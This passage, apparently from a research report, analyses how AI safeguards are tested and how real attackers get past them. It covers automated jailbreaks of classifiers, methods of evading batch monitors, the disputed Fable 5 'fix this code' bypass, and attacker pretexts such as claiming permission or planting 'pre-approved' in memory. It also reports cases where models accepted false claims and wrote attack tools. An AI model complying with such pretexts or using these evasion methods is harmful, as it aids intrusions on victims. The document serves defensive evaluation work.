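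In November 2025 they attacked two deployed systems, Anthropic's biology classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. The prefixes were universal, meaning they also worked on questions that the search had not used.

Davies and colleagues scored the answers on whether they contained specific technical details. With Anthropic's classifiers, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers added basic techniques such as asking again. With OpenAI's classifier, the average rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages exclude attempts that produced no answer, so a typical single attempt would yield less.

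Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The company knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten the classifiers without inside information. The testers still used a jailbreak written by a person to get past the model's own refusals, which are much easier to defeat than the classifiers. Developing the method also took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help, according to the institute's public summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

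### Patience and bans

The 339 contestants averaged about 80 chats an hour each. At that pace, one person would need roughly 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, to send 660,000 queries, which no human tester would do. The number of queries can't be the whole explanation, though, because all the visitors to the contest together sent more than the program did. They worked separately and followed their own ideas, while the program used the result of each query to choose later ones. The human testers were too weak to stand in for an attacker who can automate the search.

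The automated attack was unrealistic in the other direction, because UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. The company normally records every flagged request, and a customer who collects many flags is likely to lose the account. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the search triggers many flags, which would lead to bans on many systems under realistic conditions, but they don't report the number of flags.

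Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flags one query in ten and the company closes an account after 50 flags. The attack on Anthropic's system would then use up 1,320 accounts. Opening that many unnoticed would probably be harder than paying the $330.

The human tests also left out bans. Anthropic counted bounty participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times, so participants had to behave in a way that might get an ordinary customer investigated. Clymer and colleagues propose adding time to a tester's record for every ban, which would correct for this, but the published hours include no such adjustment.

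Bans matter less to an attacker with many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which covers similar query-based attacks, points out that monitoring each account separately fails if the attacker has several.

Davies and colleagues also note that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled people, who would have smaller budgets and would struggle to build this attack. That is a reasonable defence when it comes to building the attack, but a novice could reuse a published prefix without risking the bans that its developer would have had to risk. UK AISI withheld its prefixes, its code and some details of the method, and told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication.

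### Watching many requests together

UK AISI concludes that better classifiers alone may not stop the attack if they judge one exchange at a time. It recommends that companies also monitor batches of requests for suspicious patterns. A finished prefix can make a single request look harmless, but searching for that prefix takes hundreds of thousands of similar requests, many of which are flagged. Both companies have developed measures against the attack, and Anthropic also uses more powerful offline classifiers to identify jailbreak attempts.

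In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this recommendation, with Davies as one of two advisers. Their monitor groups similar requests from all users and has a language model judge each group as a whole. Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of 35 harmful requests against a classifier that judged each query on its own, and on none once they added the monitor.

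The researchers then adapted the attack. When they disguised the queries so that the monitor no longer grouped them together, the success rate rose to 97%. A different adaptation, which misled the model that judged the groups, reached 100%.

The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier. An attacker could use only 250 queries to get groups of harmless requests blocked, raising that rate by about five percentage points. A company might then decide that the monitor blocks too much to keep using.

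Sabolić and colleagues built their monitor from general-purpose models, and a company's own system might perform better. They also assumed that the defender couldn't see which account had sent a request, so this test left out bans too. A real company knows which account sent each request and could combine that information with the pattern of requests.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic had meanwhile redesigned the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the old ones. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. The new "exchange classifier" reads the question and answer together. To save computing power, later versions screen all traffic with a cheap first stage and send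 only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage in the newest version is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of its classifiers by trying to get answers to eight questions, with a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, which uses Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a jailbreak is serious if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail.

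| Version | Queries by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The newest version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation required. Unlike the first bounty, this test, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, therefore covered a system that was practical to release.

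But the apparent improvement from the third version to the fourth is based on a single discovery. Three more discoveries would have given the newest version a worse rate than the oldest. The zero for the third version also covers only attackers in the bounty; Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

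Anthropic's researchers later ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the company's deployed classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the resulting prefixes on 25 harmful biology requests with three Claude models. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier.

The automated attack also did less damage to the model's answers than many attacks devised by people. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined, which split up requests and disguised answers, cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in their safety arguments that a jailbreak will make a model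 much less capable. Their figures are for finished prefixes, and don't show whether an outsider could have developed them before losing too many accounts.

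## The Claude Fable 5 release: what testers looked for and what was reported afterwards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers of a similar design. Testers had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government forced the model offline because researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards by asking it to fix code. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the researchers had found anything dangerous. If they had, a universal jailbreak may have been the wrong thing for the earlier testers to look for.

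### What the safeguards had to hold back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous best model for general use. In one test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of software. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller at reproducing known flaws from a description, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

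Fable 5's classifiers, like the newest of Anthropic's earlier ones, work in two stages, starting with a probe. When they block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. The idea is that someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers will reach only material in the margin.

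### The tests before launch

Anthropic gave most testers a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Older Claude models could usually do these tasks, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model. Anthropic again worried most about universal jailbreaks, which its launch announcement defined narrowly as those that let a person use the model as if it had no safeguards.

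The table gives the results in the system card.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
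| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks |

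Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that Anthropic cited in the launch announcement. According to the system card, however, participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They also worked in a fixed environment, where they couldn't automate attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A paying customer could do both, so these simulated attackers had less access than real ones.

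Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, which let it split a task into small pieces. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5.

UK AISI's testers had the most success against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and UK AISI had partial success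 in about that time. The institute cautioned that it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the time it took can't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

Trajectory Labs also tried Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that UK AISI had used against earlier classifiers, and found no universal jailbreak with it. That null result is weak evidence, because the company spent only about five days on a method that takes weeks to reproduce.

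### The first disputed jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that the hacker had only persuaded the model not to refuse, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. Opus 4.8 takes over blocked requests, which may explain the answers from another model.

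Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, used a looser standard. Testers at 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks, found that 11 methods already known to them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the testing. The fall from 91 to 11 suggests real improvement, but a count of jailbreaks weights one that yields trivia the same as one that yields ransomware.

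### The Amazon report and the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It told reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

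Accounts conflict about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. The controls covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

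Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, was apparently the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report at that point. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris regards all of this as ordinary defence, because people who maintain software need to find flaws, repair them and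 check the repairs.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that Friday, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a repair often triggers the flaw in the old code, so Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output.

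### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's version the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government "reluctantly" issued the order only after Amodei refused. Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and Sacks argued that a bypass giving people access to such a weapon is hard to call anything but serious.

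A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The government had reason to be cautious on June 12, because a company with deep technical knowledge had reported a way around the safeguards and officials could not know within a day how much it exposed. Anthropic answered that other public models could already do what the bypass had allowed. An official told Axios that no other model met the bar Mythos had set, but that reply was about what the whole model can do if someone removes its safeguards.

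### Anthropic's checks and the new classifier

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report. Many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic listed could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had reached only into the safety margin.

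The exploit demonstration does not fit that conclusion well. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development. By that list, the safeguards should have blocked the exploit, even if any attacker could have got it elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Like any result from a fixed attack, that figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks reworded requests. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. Moussouris had predicted this kind of side effect, arguing that nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

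Testers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the government's specialists thought highly of the same safeguards that the administration had treated as a threat to national security. The administration lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

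### Wrong goal or overrated result?

The published evidence suggests that the government overrated this result. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find them too. Mythos 5's largest advantage over Opus 4.8 is in writing exploits, but the bypass produced only one, which Haiku could also write.

But if a strong and a weak model both find every flaw in a sample, the sample is too easy to show how much of the stronger model's ability a bypass exposes. A better test would have given Fable 5, with its original safeguards in place, code containing flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, and asked it to fix the code. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test, though flaws of that kind exist. When models searched fully patched open-source programs without hints, Mythos 5 produced a serious memory fault in 32.4% of targets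 and Opus 4.8 in 18.2%.

The testers before launch were not looking for this either. Their tasks were mostly overt attacks, whereas the Amazon researchers asked for a repair. A criminal who wants to break into one company doesn't need a universal jailbreak and may need only one flaw in software the company uses. Criminals' logs also contain plainly worded requests. Anthropic rewarded people for breaking the safeguards on attack tasks, which directed them away from asking what a customer could get without appearing to attack anything.

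Even so, the testers had found a similar weakness. The two successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that defenders might also want done, and both required participants to rework the request or its set-up for that task. ALICE had found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests unevenly. Anthropic published these findings at launch and judged them minor. It therefore knew that people could sometimes get past the safeguards with the least harmful requests, and had accepted this to keep the product usable. Anthropic and the government had not agreed in advance how serious such a finding would be.

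### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic is now working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In an early draft, Anthropic grades a cyber jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Graders score the jailbreak on four points and add up the scores to get a level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
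- **Breadth** is how many targets and types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

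If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which graders may raise but not lower.

Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today gets CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

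Amazon's bypass can be scored in the same way. The phrase "fix this code" is so ordinary that its discoverability is close to the maximum. It also worked on several flaws, and the later steps took some manual effort. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0 regardless of these other factors. If the phrase also made Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could, the gain would be high, and the ease of discovery would make the bypass more serious. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on the experiment with harder flaws.

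The scale would have given both sides common terms in June, but they probably would still have disagreed. Anthropic scored the demonstrated result, while Sacks was concerned with what the bypass might make possible. The draft partly allows for Sacks's concern, because graders may raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris's argument that nobody can fix the behaviour without weakening defence could support a higher grade.

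When gain is measured against other available models, the baseline also changes as those models do. Once two companies offer the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak that releases it from a third company's model adds little, and each company can cite the others. The comparison fairly measures what one more jailbreak adds for an attacker, but not the total risk from all the models together.

### Later tests of Fable models

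*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports an automated test from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An open-weight model without safety training wrote attacks for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation and hacking. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

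Two methods ran in full against all three models. The first was an adaptive search, like those that broke the twelve published defences. In the second, the attacking model reworded the request once, using ordinary persuasion.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

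Fable 5 was the hardest to break, but partly because it often gave no answer. It responded to 56% of the search attempts, and Opus 4.8 responded to 91%. Among the attempts that got a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1, released in September, did worst. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so some of the difference may come from a stronger attacker.

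Most of Franco's categories lie outside the areas that Anthropic's special classifiers cover, so the totals mainly measure the models' own refusals. Exploit development and ransomware attacks had success rates near zero on both Fable models, which supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are strongest where it concentrated its effort. The test can't settle the June dispute, because Franco's method starts from requests that are obviously harmful, unlike "fix this code".

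Anthropic has since relaxed its position on finding vulnerabilities. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, all users can have that model search source code for vulnerabilities, as they can with Opus 5. Three months after the shutdown, ordinary customers could therefore openly request what Fable 5 had refused the Amazon researchers. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but "critical" is only the top level of its scale.

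### What an absence of detected misuse can show

Anthropic's September misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The one misuse case involving a model of that class was illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

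This is mildly encouraging for the safeguards, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months. Attackers could also use Opus, which had weaker safeguards and was good enough for serious break-ins. Some may have given up on Fable 5 because the safeguards blocked them a few times, while others may never have tried it, possibly for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

Misuse can also go unreported because nobody detects it. As an invented example, suppose five groups had misused Fable 5 and Anthropic had an independent 10% chance of detecting each one. The chance of detecting none would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the chance of detecting each group were 90%, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000. Anthropic keeps records of all Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. This should help it detect conspicuous campaigns, but a criminal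 who pastes in a victim's source code and asks the model to fix it would look much like any other programmer.

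## What records left by real attackers show

Cisco, Anthropic and Google have published records of how criminals and spies use AI models, so outsiders can compare real attackers with simulated ones. Most of the recorded attackers wrote much simpler prompts than red teams do, and often just claimed to have permission. They also had resources that testers rarely have, such as stolen accounts and thousands of fake ones. The records mostly cover people who were careless or got caught, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn about other attackers.

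### An earlier comparison

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, while researchers study elaborate ones. The paper grew out of a seminar where some industry participants said that "real attackers guess".

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

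This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a very good gradient attack would have made the detector confident that a page was harmless. The researchers end their slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their economic argument doesn't depend on the sample. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, but researchers seldom measure cost in terms that matter to a criminal. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time. Papers on attacks usually reported the number of queries instead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted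 last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Some contain whole sessions, including the model's replies and the commands it ran. The logs include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and Talos could find them whether or not an AI company had noticed the misuse.

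Talos found no sophisticated encoding of requests. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the target. Some attackers called the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise breaking into systems set up for the purpose. Some split a job across several sessions and files. One fraud operator wrote into the model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", which saved repeating the claim in every session.

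In one case, a single false claim reversed the model's judgement. An operator wanted to send emails labelled as account updates to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the service. The model accepted this and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

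One unskilled attacker wanted a model to write a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The attacker claimed to be testing the protection on a home network, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the tool. The attacker understood little of the code and mostly complained when something didn't work. Later prompts mentioned Android televisions, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then started to object, and continued to do so when the attacker insisted that the devices were virtual machines.

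By then the model had supplied the basic tool. A test that recorded only the ending would count the conversation as a success for the safeguards. The refusals did have some effect, because the operator couldn't repair or extend the tool without the model and had to keep arguing with it.

The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus avoided such arguments. The toolkit could carry out an intrusion without human involvement, from finding a target to securing lasting access. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles, which followed 15 written playbooks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* explains that no agent had the full objective, so no single task resembled a complete attack. The operators also wrote their instructions in neutral language. They broke into a series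 of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused anything.

Unlike most of Claude Fable 5's testers, Hephaestus's operators avoided requests that looked like attacks. A classifier that judges each exchange separately is poorly suited to stopping this, which is why UK AISI wants companies to monitor requests in batches.

Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little, but its cases are more mixed. Models repeatedly asked one novice for proof of permission and refused to build a fake form for stealing passwords. Another operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack an app on the messaging service Telegram, then gave up and used an uncensored model. Talos doesn't count logs or refusals, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from its report. People who gave up after a refusal would also have left less evidence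 for Talos to find.

Talos also couldn't always tell whether someone had permission to attack their targets. Security professionals use toolkits like Hephaestus legitimately, and one set of logs apparently came from an honest bug-bounty hunter with more than 40 findings. Some of the "real attackers" may have been authorised testers.

Evidence from Google supports the finding about simple pretexts. Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised. When Gemini refused, the attacker presented the same task as a capture-the-flag exercise, got useful help, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group that, while looking for flaws in routers, told Gemini to act as a security expert. In early 2026, Google's analysts saw no attacker with "breakthrough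 capabilities" for getting past the core security of leading models.

### What 832 banned accounts wanted

Talos's logs are most useful for studying how attackers phrase requests. The largest source here on what attackers want is Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The three work at Anthropic and studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

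Most attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The rest could have done this with ordinary hacking tools, so the low figure doesn't show that they failed to get that far. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, so a test confined to a chat window would not reproduce how most of them worked.

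Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, and a high score doesn't mean the attack succeeded.

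An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for roughly 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak predictor (*r* = 0.27). Lateral movement was the strongest predictor of a high score. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

If this holds more widely, developers can't make a simulated attacker representative just by choosing the right level of skill. They also have to decide which parts of an attack the tester hands to the model. But the way Anthropic selected the accounts may have made skill and danger look less connected than they are. The 832 accounts were the banned ones with enough detail to map, which probably leaves out many people who were neither skilled nor dangerous.

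The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and attacked roughly thirty organisations. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Automation set the group apart. It connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools and built software that let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next, deciding for itself what to try and which data to collect. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Testers who asked a model for help with each of the 30 techniques separately would miss most of what made this group dangerous.

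Other attackers no longer have to build such software themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several groups were using public frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of the same work. Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

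### Stolen keys and fake accounts

Tests of a model's safeguards usually begin after the tester has logged in. Real attackers have to get access first, and many steal it. Software that uses a commercial model identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works like a password and links usage to the account that is billed for it. Anthropic's September report, which found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, describes several groups that searched for other people's keys.

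A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist wrote a program to search publicly available software packages for exposed keys, and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and extorts its owners, took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

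A Russian-speaking criminal group obtained keys for several providers' models by planting instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The group then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. The attempt still shows a risk in pre-release testing, because outside testers may have access that criminals want.

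According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity. Prompt tests don't cover any of these advantages. That omission matters when a developer counts on bans to slow attackers down, but not when a test only measures whether a classifier blocks a certain request, since a tester with an approved account already has access. If the company shuts off a stolen key, the owner loses service and the attacker switches to another key. The time that Clymer and colleagues would add for each ban should therefore depend on how quickly the attacker can find or buy new keys.

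Google has seen attackers obtain access on a similar scale. Its Threat Intelligence Group describes one suspected Chinese group that tried to use a script to open premium accounts and immediately cancel them, and another that used software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Criminals also planted code in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to several AI providers, to steal passwords and keys.

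The largest numbers come from illicit distillation, or training on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned their pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, they quickly switched to a second pool. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* also reports more than 100,000 prompts designed to copy Gemini's reasoning. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation in the same week as Anthropic's report.

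UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers relied on accounts exempt from bans, but given these figures, a developer can't assume that no real attacker has enough accounts to manage without that exemption. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day, so it could have sent the attack's 660,000 queries in under six hours. It also had more accounts than the 1,320 in the earlier invented example. The comparison is imperfect, because requests for coding help raise fewer alarms than requests about biological weapons, and few attackers have a large company's resources.

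### When simple methods stop working

Distillation also provides the clearest example of real attackers adapting to a safeguard. Anthropic tries to keep customers from seeing Claude's full reasoning, which is valuable for training. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. The great majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Nasr and colleagues used a similar loop against the twelve published defences.

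A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage automated a similar loop against ordinary security software. Its AI agents checked whether antivirus products detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Apruzzese and colleagues had argued that attackers avoid elaborate methods because simple ones take fewer resources. AI agents reduce the resources needed to keep trying, so this argument for ignoring adaptive attacks is weaker than it was in 2022.

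Other attackers responded to a strong safeguard by switching models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, it gave up after the safeguards degraded its results and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu still got material from other models. A red team assigned to one model can't switch, so its failure to get past a safeguard doesn't show how much harm the safeguard prevents overall.

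### Tests and records side by side

The table compares common features of tests with what the records contain. Not every test has the features in the middle column. For example, Fable 5's testers also tried multi-step tasks.

| | Common in tests | Observed in real attackers |
|---|---|---|
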